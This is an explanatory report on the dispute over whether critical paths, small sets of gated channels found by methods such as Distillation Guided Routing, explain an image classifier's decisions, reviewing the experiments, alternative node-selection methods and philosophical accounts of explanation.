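# Do critical paths in a neural network explain its decisions?

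## What is the dispute about?

A critical path is a small set of units, spread across a neural network's layers, that is enough on its own to reproduce the network's decision about one input. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) proposed looking for such paths to explain an image classifier's decisions. But in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) wrote that such a path is "still more of an activation pattern than a real explanation".

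The explicit dispute consists of little more than one method, one verdict and one later experimental critique. But the underlying question also arises for researchers who study "circuits" in language models. They too pick out a few internal parts of a network as the mechanism of some behaviour, and have to say what makes this an explanation. Their debate is separate and has its own claims.

### Layers, channels and activations

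A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the one before and produces a new list for the next. The first list is the input (for a photograph, its pixel values), and the last contains a score for each possible answer. One neuron computes each number in between. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

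In the networks at issue here the simple function is usually ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. If $a^{i-1}$ stands for the outputs of the previous layer, then layer $i$ computes

$$z^i = \theta^i a^{i-1} + b^i, \qquad a^i = \max(0, z^i),$$

where $\theta^i$ holds the weights and $b^i$ the biases. The number that a unit outputs for a given input is its activation. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −4 and a bias of −1. If it receives 3 and 1, the sum is 1 and so is the activation. If it receives 1 and 3, the sum is −11 and the activation is zero. A neuron at zero is "dead" on that input, although it may well be active on the next one.

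Image classifiers rely mostly on convolutional layers, in which the network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the whole picture and records the response at each position. The map of these responses is called a channel. One channel might respond to vertical edges wherever they occur, another to patches of fur, and a third to a pattern that has no name. Wang and colleagues build paths from whole channels, while some later researchers use single neurons. This report uses "node" for either.

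According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one image. Its roughly 100 layers have between 64 and 2,048 channels each.

### Explaining one decision after the fact

In one sense, a complete explanation of any network's decision is always available. Gilpin and colleagues point out that you can print every operation and parameter. Nobody could do much with the printout, so they judge explanations on both completeness and interpretability. An explanation is more complete when it describes the system more accurately, so that a person can anticipate its behaviour in more situations. It is more interpretable when it is simpler and uses vocabulary that means something to the reader. These goals conflict, and most methods give up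 some of one to gain more of the other.

The methods in this dispute are post hoc, meaning that the researcher studies how a trained network arrived at an answer without changing its weights. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish two questions about such a network. The first is why a particular input led to a particular output, which they compare to asking for a program's execution trace. The second is what information the network contains, which is more like asking about the program's data structures. A critical path addresses the first question, while a description of what a channel responds to addresses the second. Much of the argument is about whether an answer to the first is useful without an answer to the second.

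When a trained classifier labels a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, as "tench", Wang and colleagues look for the critical path behind that label. They give each channel a control gate, which is a non-negative multiplier that they learn separately for each photograph. They push as many gates as they can towards zero while keeping the label the same. The channels whose gates remain above zero are the critical nodes, and these nodes, linked from layer to layer, form the path. The path is a list of gate values, about 4,000 for VGG-16, the network in the main experiments.

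"Critical" can mean sufficient or necessary. A set of nodes is sufficient if it reproduces the decision when the rest are removed, and necessary if the decision fails without it. The gates are trained to find a sufficient set. Wang and colleagues, however, define critical nodes as necessary ones, channels that would badly damage the network's performance if set to zero, and they test this separately by switching nodes off.

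### What the survey asks of an explanation

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human can understand. They build on a definition by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. Wang and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, cite the same pair and use nearly the same wording. The survey adds a condition to each half of the definition.

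Zhang and colleagues say that explanations are ideally logical rules of the form "if P, then Q", or something that can be converted into such rules, but add that people are often content with the key elements of a rule and rarely insist on the full one. The understandable terms used in explanations come from domain knowledge, or from common knowledge if the task requires no more. For images, these terms are patches or visual concepts such as colours, materials, textures, parts and objects. For language they are words, and for genetic sequences they are motifs, the short recurring patterns that biologists already work with.

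Zhang and colleagues count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though a developer may find it overwhelming, and they say the same of a deep decision tree. They don't require an interpretable system to be short, or simple enough for someone to run in their head. So their objection to critical paths can't be length. They would accept a path of a thousand nodes if the nodes stood for something a person could understand.

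The survey also ranks explanations by type, from most to least explanatory power:

1. Rules state a condition and a result. A rule for one image might be that the network chose its label because certain features are present and certain others absent.
2. Hidden semantics say what a neuron or layer inside the network responds to, for instance the heads of animals.
3. Attribution gives each part of the input a share of the credit. Its usual product is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that counted most.
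4. Examples point to other cases, such as the training images that did most to produce the answer.

The explanations become less explicit further down the list. A saliency map is only a mask laid over a picture. The viewer has to put the explanation into words, something like "the network said this because it focused on that part", and hope that the highlighted part corresponds to a concept. Zhang and colleagues write that implicit explanations are, strictly speaking, incomplete until a person has interpreted them, and that people usually do this automatically.

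### A verdict at odds with its own table

The survey's overview table lists critical paths under rules, the strongest type of explanation, among the methods that explain a single prediction of an already trained network. Given the points above, one would expect a list of gate values to rank near the bottom. The only other method in the same cell produces output that does read like a rule about which features are present and absent. In the text, Zhang and colleagues withdraw most of the credit, saying that Wang and colleagues did not go further with a representation that people may be unable to understand.

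The two judgements are compatible if the ranking concerns an explanation's form and the verdict concerns its vocabulary. "If channels 12, 40 and 301 carry these values, the answer is tench" has the form of a rule, but its terms are channel numbers, which are not part of anyone's knowledge of fish. This interpretation is a reconstruction, since the verdict takes up only a couple of sentences, but it follows from the two halves of the survey's definition.

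Even if a critical path without descriptions of its nodes counts as a rule, it is a limited one, because it applies to only one photograph. An ordinary rule covers cases beyond the one that prompted it, but the gates of a critical path have to be learned from scratch for each new photograph. A path with a description attached to each node would arguably fit better in the table's cell for methods that explain hidden semantics for a single input. Zhang and colleagues list no explicit method there, noting only that many local attribution methods could be adapted to explain a hidden neuron instead of the final output.

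They criticize saliency maps less harshly, seeing only "a small gap" between them and "real explanations", even though attribution ranks two places below rules. This is presumably because a viewer can recognize a fin in a highlighted patch of a photograph without help. The label "channel 301" gives a viewer nothing to recognize, so the viewer can't automatically supply the interpretation that completes a saliency map.

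Zhang and colleagues' verdict is conditional. Just before dismissing the paths as explanations, they say that one can explore the critical nodes and assign meanings to them, and that the paths then become local explanations. They object only that this work has not been done.

Wang and colleagues claim that "semantic concepts" emerge in their paths. They grouped images by their gate values, either one layer at a time or over the whole path, and found that the groups matched object classes or similar compositions, such as a tench seen from the side. This finding is about groups of paths and doesn't show what any single channel means, so the survey's description is fair on this point. Wang and colleagues also describe their representation as "a new form of activations", which is close to what their critics later called it.

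Other researchers had already partly met the condition. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) defines a critical path as the few neurons that contribute most to one class, and shows what a neuron responds to by generating images that excite it as strongly as possible. Those paths describe a whole class of objects, so they don't establish how the network classified one particular photograph. The original team, Wang, Su and colleagues, also returned to the subject in *Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks* (2020). They claim to reveal "layerwise semantic behavior" and to produce more accurate visual explanations, though a description of each layer is still coarser than a description of each node.

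### Two senses of "activation pattern"

The central phrase in the verdict, "activation pattern", has a technical meaning that Zhang and colleagues almost certainly did not intend. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines it as an assignment of "on" or "off" to every neuron in a ReLU network. In an example from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), each hidden layer has three neurons, and the pattern (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0) means that the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off.

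ReLU either passes a sum through or blocks it, so once you know the pattern of which neurons are on, the remaining computation is only multiplication and addition. The neuron from the earlier example, with inputs $x$ and $y$, computes $2x - 4y - 1$ when it is on and zero when it is off. Hanin and Rolnick explain that the whole network computes a single linear function on all inputs that share a pattern. The pattern and the weights together therefore give an exact formula for the output in terms of the pixels, and *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) uses the pattern as a starting point for interpretation. In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, the formula is accurate for those inputs, but its vocabulary is still pixels.

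In its verdict, the survey uses "activation patterns" loosely to mean a record of which nodes were active or important, without an account of what they stand for. Elsewhere, it uses the same phrase for ideal templates of what a channel's map should look like. A critical path differs from an activation pattern in the technical sense because its gates take graded values and apply to whole channels, and because it leaves out channels that were active but dispensable. This distinction matters because *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021), the experimental critique of the method, uses the technical definition in its proofs.

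### What the objection leaves open

Calling something "more of an activation pattern than a real explanation" presupposes a standard for real explanations. The survey's standard, rules in the vocabulary of the domain, is one of several. Someone who wants to know which parts of a machine produced an output may be satisfied with less, or may want something that a list of labels can't provide.

The survey's remedy also assumes that the path is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computed. A path could have a clear description for every node and still be unfaithful, because the channels that reproduce an answer when the others are suppressed may not be the ones that produced it when the whole network was running. Khakzar and colleagues argue that the original method of selecting paths allows this failure. They also found that the path changes with the gates' starting values, so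 one decision might have several paths, each sufficient to reproduce it and each suggesting a different explanation.

Labelling the nodes is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues themselves report that a channel in a high layer may respond to a mixture of patterns, and that encoding a single concept often takes several channels. Some nodes may therefore have no short, accurate description.

A path might also be useful without labels for its channels. Wang and colleagues used paths to detect adversarial images, which are altered so slightly that people see no difference although the network changes its answer. They trained a second classifier to tell the paths of altered images from those of real ones, and it worked without anyone having to say what any channel meant.

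## How is a critical path found, and what did the first experiments show?

Wang and colleagues call their procedure Distillation Guided Routing. Distillation means training a small network to imitate the output of a large one. Here the large network is the full classifier, the small one is the same classifier with most of its channels turned down, and training changes only the gates.

### Thirty steps for one photograph

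Every gate starts at 1, which leaves the network exactly as it was. Wang and colleagues run the full network on the photograph and note the probability it gives to each class. They then look for gate values that make the following loss as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;+\; 0.05 \sum_j \lambda_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the full network's probability for class $i$, $q_i$ is the gated network's probability for the same class, and $\lambda_j$ is the gate on channel $j$. The first sum is the cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the gated network's probabilities match the full network's. The second sum penalizes open gates, so training shrinks any gate that does little to improve the match.

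Take an invented network with three channels and two classes. On some photograph the full network gives "tench" a probability of 0.9 and "goldfish" 0.1. Three possible settings of the gates compare as follows:

| Gates | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Charge for gates | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.325 | 0.150 | 0.475 |
| (1.2, 0, 0) | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.336 | 0.060 | 0.396 |
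| (0, 0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The cross-entropy isn't zero even when the match is perfect, because the full network spreads its probability over more than one class. Moving from the first setting to the second raises the cross-entropy by 0.011 but lowers the gate penalty by 0.090, so the path with a single channel has the lower total loss. Closing the last gate would lower the penalty by another 0.060 but raise the cross-entropy by 0.357.

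The gate of 1.2 makes the surviving channel's output larger than it was in the full network. Wang and colleagues allow this so that the remaining channels can make up for the missing ones. They cap the gates at 10, which they describe as a loose bound, to keep the arithmetic stable. They rule out negative gates because these would reverse the sign of a channel's output and drastically change what the later layers receive.

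Wang and colleagues train the gates by ordinary gradient descent. At each step, they compute how a small change in each gate would affect the loss, move every gate in the direction that lowers it, and return any gate outside the range from 0 to 10 to that range. After 30 steps, they keep the lowest-loss gate values that left the network's top label unchanged. If no setting preserved the label, they reset all the gates to 1 and count the whole network as the path.

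The check on the label is necessary because minimizing the loss can change the label. Suppose the full network gives two classes probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Gates that shift these to 0.48 and 0.52 reverse the prediction but raise the cross-entropy by only about 0.01, whereas closing one gate that stood at 1 lowers the loss by 0.05. Without the check, the path with the lowest loss could produce a different label from the one it is supposed to explain.

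The method trains the gates to reproduce the full network's prediction and never uses the photograph's correct label, so it can find a path for a wrong prediction as readily as for a right one.

The gates' starting value and the number of steps help determine which gates are still open at the end. The penalty on open gates pushes them all toward zero equally, and if a channel has no effect on the answer, nothing else moves its gate. With the published learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9 (momentum carries part of each step over into the next), such a gate needs 29 of the 30 steps to fall from 1 to zero. Khakzar and colleagues found that the path changes with the starting value, and they note that the original paper sets this value to 1 without discussing the choice.

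Wang and colleagues penalize large gate values to keep most gates near zero. They assume, based on what they call common claims, that sparse models are easier to interpret than dense ones. None of their experiments tests whether people find a sparse path easier to understand than a dense one.

### How many channels are enough?

The main experiments, from 2018, used VGG-16, an old image classifier. Wang and colleagues computed a path for each of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared their method with two simpler ones. Adaptive Weight Routing repeatedly removes the 2% of nodes with the smallest weights, while Adaptive Activation Routing removes the 2% with the smallest activations. Both stop when the top label changes.

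| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Share of nodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VGG-16 | 70.79% | 89.99% | 100% |
| Adaptive Weight Routing | 70.79% | 85.42% | 89.23% |
| Adaptive Activation Routing | 70.79% | 84.85% | 88.77% |
| Distillation Guided Routing | 70.79% | 88.54% | 13.51% |

Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct, is 70.79% in every row because all three methods accept only paths that leave the first choice unchanged. It would be the same even if the paths had nothing to do with how the network works.

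Top-5 accuracy is more informative because the selection rule doesn't fix the order of classes below first place. This measure counts an image as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest scores. Distillation Guided Routing keeps far fewer nodes than the other two methods but loses only about 1.5 points, compared with roughly 5 for the others. The gated network therefore preserves much of the full network's ranking as well as its top class. However, the gates were trained to do this, since the cross-entropy covers all 1,000 classes.

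The gap between 13.5% and 89% is large, but the baselines are weak. They stop the first time the label changes, so they reach 89% after only five or six rounds of removal and can't recover from a bad one. They also can't turn up the remaining channels to compensate. Distillation Guided Routing can turn channels up, and it can pass through settings that give the wrong label on the way to better ones. The comparison shows that trained gates find much smaller sufficient sets than greedy removal does, but not that these sets are the smallest possible, or that any of the channels in them played the same part before the others were turned down.

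A path of this kind is also still large. VGG-16 has about 4,000 gates, so a path with 13.5% of them includes more than 500 channels for one photograph.

### Switching the critical channels off

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critical channels are necessary. In the full network, they set some of these channels to zero, starting with those that had the largest gates, and left the other channels unchanged. Zeroing the top 1% of the critical channels, which is five or six channels or 0.13% of all those in the network, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92 points. Zeroing all the critical channels reduced accuracy almost to zero.

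This is the best evidence in the paper that the gates pick out something important. The training doesn't test what happens when the critical channels fail in an otherwise intact network, so the full network could have had plenty of substitutes for them.

Wang and colleagues don't report, alongside these figures, what happens when they switch off five or six random channels for comparison, or the five or six most active ones. Switching off random channels would probably do much less damage, since the baselines could remove about a tenth of the network before the label changed. The effect of switching off the most active channels is harder to predict. If it did as much damage as the original test, the training would have added little to simply looking at the activations.

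### Photographs with similar paths

Wang and colleagues group photographs by their gate values, using each path as a description of its photograph. This is what they mean by "a new form of activations". They prefer the full list of values to a list of selected channels because the values also show how much weight each channel received.

The first experiment examined one layer at a time. Two standard clustering algorithms grouped the photographs by that layer's gates alone, and three scores compared the clusters with the true classes. One score measured whether each cluster contained only a single class, another whether each class ended up in a single cluster, and the third combined the two. All three rose from the early layers to the late ones. The gates in late layers therefore carry information about the class, but this is expected, since the training fits them to the network's class probabilities.

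The clusters within a class are more interesting, because the class label can't explain them. Using the gates from all layers, Wang and colleagues found that the tench pictures split into side views of the fish, anglers squatting with their catch, and a remainder of difficult pictures, one of them rotated. Among the bald eagles, one cluster held mostly close-ups of heads, and another held single birds perched against a clear background. A picture of two eagles in a distant tree formed its own cluster. These examples are hand-picked, so Wang and colleagues also ran a larger comparison with human judges.

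The researchers chose 100 classes at random and recruited four workers for each, 400 in total, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw two ways of dividing a class into clusters and judged which clusters looked more consistent. One division came from the paths. The other came either from the ordinary activations of VGG-16's last pooling layer or from a Feedback network, an earlier design that also uses gates but puts one on every neuron.

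| Compared with | Preferred the clusters from paths | Preferred the alternative | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| Feedback-network gates | 38% | 35% | 27% |

The preference for paths over ordinary activations is clear. But the path describes every convolutional layer, while the activations came from one late layer, so part of the advantage may come from including the earlier layers, where details of layout are easier to find. The result against the Feedback network is close to a tie. If each percentage rests on 400 judgements, the three-point difference is 12 votes, which chance could easily produce. Wang and colleagues claim only a slight advantage there and put more weight on the path's smaller size, about 4,000 numbers per image compared with some 13 million for the Feedback network.

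Neither comparison tested whether anyone understood a path. The workers saw groups of photographs, but no gates, channels or decisions to explain. Wang and colleagues present the study as meeting a requirement called explanation continuity, roughly that similar inputs should have similar explanations. A good explanation may well need this property, but many things that explain nothing may also have it. For example, similar photographs would also have similar average colours.

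### From single photographs to whole classes

Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, learned one set of gates for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes instead of one for each photograph. They trained each set on all the images of its class and an equal number from other classes, and kept no more than half of the channels. On a map that placed similar sets of gates close together, related classes such as French loaf, cheeseburger and hot dog tended to be neighbours. But another group contained airliner, lighthouse and boathouse, whose photographs may have little in common beyond sky and water. They also computed saliency maps from the gated networks instead of the full ones, and measured how often the highlighted region failed to locate the object. The error fell in 16 of 18 combinations of network and saliency method,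 and rose for two methods on ResNet-50. For the simplest method on VGG-16, it fell from 48.01% to 44.21%. The class paths in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* are smaller, with 90% fewer neurons in the higher layers than the original network. They recognize 98.6% of the images of their own class, but also accept 11.0% of the images from other classes.

In their 2020 paper on critical subnetworks, Wang and colleagues worked with paths for single images and for whole classes, and again defined "critical" by necessity. They claim to produce more accurate visual explanations by applying attribution methods to the subnetworks, which they also use to detect adversarial images. In this line of work, paths are now used to produce another kind of explanation. A person who wants to know why the network answered "fireboat" looks at a highlighted region of the photograph rather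 than at the list of channels.

### Other ways to choose the nodes

The simplest alternative to learned gates is to select the most active nodes as the path. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) show in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* how this can go wrong. For a photograph that ResNet-101 should label as a Shetland sheepdog, the most active channel they found responds to a ball, and the second most active responds to a dog's head. A channel can be very active because the object it responds to is plainly visible in the picture, yet have little influence on the label.

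Liu and colleagues select nodes by relevance instead. They want the smallest set of nodes that preserves the prediction, which is almost the same goal as that of Distillation Guided Routing. An exact search is impractical in a large network, so they approximate the effect of removing a channel by multiplying its activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the prediction changes as the activation changes. Suppose the ball channel has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, and a channel for dogs' ears has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2. The products are 0.1 and 0.6, so the ear channel ranks as more critical. In the real example, too, the ball channel is no longer among the five most critical. But they select nodes one layer at a time, keeping all the other layers intact, so the combined path may fail to reproduce the decision even if each layer's set is sufficient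 on its own.

Khakzar and colleagues give up the requirement that the path reproduce the decision by itself. They rank every neuron in the network by its contribution to the output and keep, for instance, the top 10%. In the cheaper of their two versions, the contribution of a neuron with activation $a$ is

$$c = \left| a \, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a} \right|,$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output. This is again activation times gradient, and one pass through the network is enough to compute it. The other version approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. It averages the difference a neuron makes over all possible combinations of the other neurons in its layer. Even a layer of 64 neurons has $2^{63}$ such combinations for each neuron, so Khakzar and colleagues instead raise the activation from zero to its actual value in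 50 small steps and average the gradient along the way. Under both versions a dead neuron has a contribution of zero and can't earn a place on the path, whereas they found that learned gates do select some neurons that were dead in the original run.

Another approach, *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022), uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It works backwards from the output, looking first for the neurons in the last hidden layer whose activations are most informative about the answer, then for the neurons one layer earlier that are most informative about those, and so on. In practice, it uses an approximation that relates each layer directly to the output. The method needs many images with the same predicted class, because a single image has no uncertainty to reduce. It is meant to show whether the network reaches one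 answer in several ways. In Inception-v3, another image classifier, it separates photographs of a single goldfish from photographs of a shoal.

Vu and colleagues also tested their method on networks where they had some idea of the right answer. They trained a small network to recognize the ten handwritten digits, then retrained it to say only whether a digit was even or odd. They expected the retrained network to still handle each digit differently. The neurons they selected let them sort the images by digit, most cleanly when they asked for five groups, the number of digits in each category. They could also use the selected neurons to tell this network from one trained only on even and odd. Vu and colleagues expected this mechanism but had not confirmed it independently, and the 2018 experiments on critical paths include no comparable check.

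They are mistaken to criticize Distillation Guided Routing for requiring a retrained model, at least for the published method, because Wang and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and optimize only the gates. But their other criticism, that nothing guarantees the modified network reaches its answer in the same way as the original, still holds.

One way around this is to build path selection into the network from the start. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) add a small module to each layer that uses the layer's input to select which filters to run. During training, they reward selections that carry information about the image's class, penalize the use of too many filters, and push each filter to respond only to particular kinds of object. The path is then the set of filters the network ran. This method explains the new network, but it can't show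 how an existing classifier, trained without such modules, reached its decisions.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines networks that learn how to route information across their layers. It concludes that the average routing weights are best treated as "candidate pathways" until interventions show which of them affect the decision. This warning applies less directly to the work of Li and colleagues, where unselected filters don't run at all, but some of the filters that do run may make no difference to the answer.

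Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, trace single pixels forward through a trained VGG-16 without gates or extra modules. They use rotated copies of the network's own filters to calculate how strongly each pixel reaches each channel, and the original run determines where ReLU and pooling block a pixel's path. They report that the strongest pathways mostly pass through the channels that matter most for the classification, and they attribute this agreement to the pathways and the channels' importance being calculated with the same filters. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if two independent methods had found the same channels.

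In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) define a path as a sequence of clusters. They run all the training images through a network, sort each layer's activations into clusters, and record which clusters each image passes through. In a network for handwritten digits, four paths account for 97.3% of the zeros, and the average image for each path shows a different style of writing a zero. A few zeros (0.14%) pass through a cluster made up mostly of sixes. These paths are short enough to draw on one page, and a person can recognize the images that accompany them. But a cluster is a group of images with similar activations and can't be switched off like a channel, so the path doesn't identify any part of the network as responsible for the answer. İrsoy and Alpaydın observe that each input causes "a different activation pattern" and offer a summary of those patterns as the explanation, whereas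 Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same words to deny that a critical path was an explanation.

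## What would make a path an explanation?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what an explanation is, but several of their accounts set more definite conditions than the survey does with "a real explanation". To compare them, suppose that a classifier labels a photograph "Shetland sheepdog" and a researcher uses Distillation Guided Routing to find the critical path. The result is a list of about 500 entries, such as "layer 4, channel 57, gate 0.8" and "layer 12, channel 301, gate 1.3", with no description of any channel.

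### Deriving the label from a law

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that scientists explain an event by deriving it. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) summarize the model in *Evaluating Explanations*, an explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. A law has to be true of every case, and not by accident. For example, it is a law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure. If every member of some school board is bald, that is only a coincidence.

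Deriving the sheepdog label from the list requires a premise such as "whenever the gates have these values, the network labels the image a Shetland sheepdog". That premise is probably false. A gate only multiplies a channel's output, and the list doesn't include that output. With the same gates and a photograph of a teapot, the channels would have different outputs, and the network could well produce another label.

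The label does follow from the photograph and the weights together. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a complete record of a network's computation on one input, much like the printout Gilpin and colleagues had in mind, is a formal proof that the input gives that output. A critical path shortens the proof, because the gated network reaches the same label with far fewer channels. But the shorter proof is about the gated network. To conclude anything about the full network, the researcher also has to know that both networks give the same label, and knows this only from having run both.

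A law would also have to cover more than one photograph. Paths for whole classes come closer, but classifying images by them still produces some errors, so they are regularities with exceptions. Even a rule without exceptions would describe only one trained network, which makes it look more like an accidental generalization, such as the one about the school board, than a law like the one about gases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't require explanations to fit the deductive model, but they count an appeal to general laws as a merit. They find that circuit explanations mostly lack this merit, because few principles predict which circuits a network will contain.

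### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's 2003 account relies on interventions instead of laws. An intervention changes one variable without changing anything else that could affect the outcome. If the outcome then changes, the variable is a cause. Rabiza's 2024 paper on explainable AI (XAI), *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how the philosopher Stefan Buijsman applied Woodward's account to AI. Buijsman holds that a good explanation lets someone work out what would have happened in a reasonable range of other circumstances.

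The bare list does better by this standard than by Hempel and Oppenheim's, because it identifies channels that a researcher can change. When Wang and colleagues switched off the most critical ones, accuracy fell by about half, so the network's answers do depend on them. High activations alone could not have shown this. But the network still labelled many photographs correctly without these channels, so one would have to run the test on this particular sheepdog to find out whether its label depends on them. Training the gates doesn't isolate the effect of any one channel either, because it adjusts about 4,000 gates together.

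The more serious gap is that the list alone can't answer the questions most people would ask about the dog. It lets you ask what would happen without channel 301, but not whether the network would have given the same answer if a fence had hidden the dog's ears, or if the dog had been standing on sand instead of grass. To answer those questions from the list, you would need to know how the changes to the picture affect channel 301. You could also answer them without the path, by editing the photograph and running the network again.

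### Parts, activities and organization

Some philosophers think an explanation must do more than cite a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a metal rod that gets longer when heated. One could cite the law that all metals expand when heated, or one could describe the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, increasing the average distance between them and so the length of the rod.

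The standard account of mechanisms comes from a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. As Rabiza reports it, a mechanism consists of entities and activities. Entities are parts with properties such as location and structure, and activities are how those parts produce change. A part's function is the role it plays through its activities. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism more compactly as a set of entities and activities organized to produce or maintain some phenomenon.

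The sheepdog list contains only entities. In a neural network, the activities are already known: every channel performs the same simple arithmetic, and the weights determine how strongly each channel affects the next. If you add the weights to the list, you have the parts, activities and organization in full numerical detail, at least for the gated network. This is still unsatisfying because it doesn't tell you each channel's function, for instance that one combines two edges into the outline of an ear.

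Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a case where researchers did find the functions. Chris Olah and colleagues studied a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects curves. It spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Units that respond to edges at a given angle feed units that respond to rough beginnings of lines. The network builds these into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. The team tested the curve detectors on natural photographs, and then on artificial images, to rule out that they responded only to certain curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the same procedure, and it responded very similarly to the original.

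Rabiza uses this case to illustrate three steps by which scientists discover mechanisms. In decomposition, they break the system into parts, or its capacity into smaller tasks. In localization, they assign each task to a part. In recomposition, which is optional, they build a working model from what they have learned. Distillation Guided Routing only partly completes the first step. It sorts the architecture's existing channels into necessary and dispensable ones, but it doesn't identify any smaller tasks to assign to them, so it can't proceed to localization.

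The gated network is a smaller system that does the same job, but it reuses the trained weights, so it would work just as well if nobody understood them. This makes it different from a recomposition like the hand-built curve detector, which could hardly have worked unless the researchers had understood the original more or less correctly.

A strict mechanist might deny that a neural network is a mechanism. Craver requires a complete mechanistic explanation to include every relevant part and operation, but a network is an abstract computation that a chip carries out as matrix arithmetic. Rabiza answers that a description of the network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out the physical details. That seems right for the sheepdog, because the label doesn't depend on which brand of processor did the multiplication.

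### The shape of the network

Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, published in the journal *Synthese*, turns to explanations that cite the pattern of connections in a system and leave aside what each part does. He takes his conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. A topological property $F$ explains an empirical fact $G$ if and only if four things hold:

1. The system has $F$.
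2. $G$ is the case.
3. If the system had had a different topological property, the empirical fact would have been different too.
4. That the system has $F$ answers the question why $G$ is the case.

His simplest example comes from a 2014 essay by Olah. A small network has to separate two classes of points on a line. Class A lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and class B lies from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A single hidden unit with a smooth, steadily rising activation function can stretch or compress the line, but the points stay in the same order. A stays between the two halves of B, so no single cut can separate the classes. With two hidden units, the network can bend the line into a curve in a plane, where one straight cut can separate them. Having only one hidden unit makes failure mathematically necessary, which explains the failure without following any particular calculation.

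The connections in a critical path contribute almost nothing to this account, even though the word "path" suggests that they should. In VGG-16, every channel in one convolutional layer feeds every channel in the next. If you replaced channel 301 with an unselected channel from the same layer, a diagram of the path would have exactly the same shape. But the gated network might no longer recognize the dog, because that depends on which channels are selected.

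On a looser reading, one could treat a critical path as an influential subgraph of the kind GNNExplainer finds. Rabiza also discusses this tool, which is made for networks that take a graph as input. In one example, the graph represents friendships, the network predicts that a certain person will play basketball, and the tool picks out the group of friends who like ball games as the reason. The original tool estimates the group's influence from gradients. A later version, CF-GNNExplainer, deletes connections and checks whether the prediction changes, as the third condition requires. The switching-off experiments could be cited as similar support for critical paths. But the basketball explanation is easy to follow because its nodes are people with known interests. Without those interests, it would show only that persons 12, 40 and 301 know one another, which would be no more helpful than the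 sheepdog list.

According to Rabiza, many of the technical studies he reviews show only that a topological property correlates with good or bad performance, not that it causes it. He calls such results "candidate explanations". Critical paths have somewhat better support than most of these because Wang and colleagues intervened on the channels.

### Does anyone have to understand it?

None of these accounts settles the main disagreement, which is whether an explanation has to be understandable to a person. Philosophers call the two sides the ontic view and the epistemic view.

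On the ontic view, which Wesley Salmon and later Craver defended, the explanation of an event is the mechanism itself. The photograph made certain channels respond, these made others respond, and the label came out. This happened whether or not anyone was watching, just as bacteria caused plague deaths before anyone had heard of bacteria. Defenders of this view have a good reason to leave understanding out of the definition, because people can feel they understand something when they don't. If understanding were the only test, a convincing story about ears and fur could pass it even when the network had relied on the grass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which plausible explanations of networks turned out to be incomplete or even wholly invented.

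On the epistemic view, an explanation is a representation that gives someone understanding. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen describe mechanistic explanation as "explaining why by explaining how" and treat it as something scientists do, using diagrams and descriptions. Henk de Regt considers understanding to be the aim of science, and explanation the means of achieving it.

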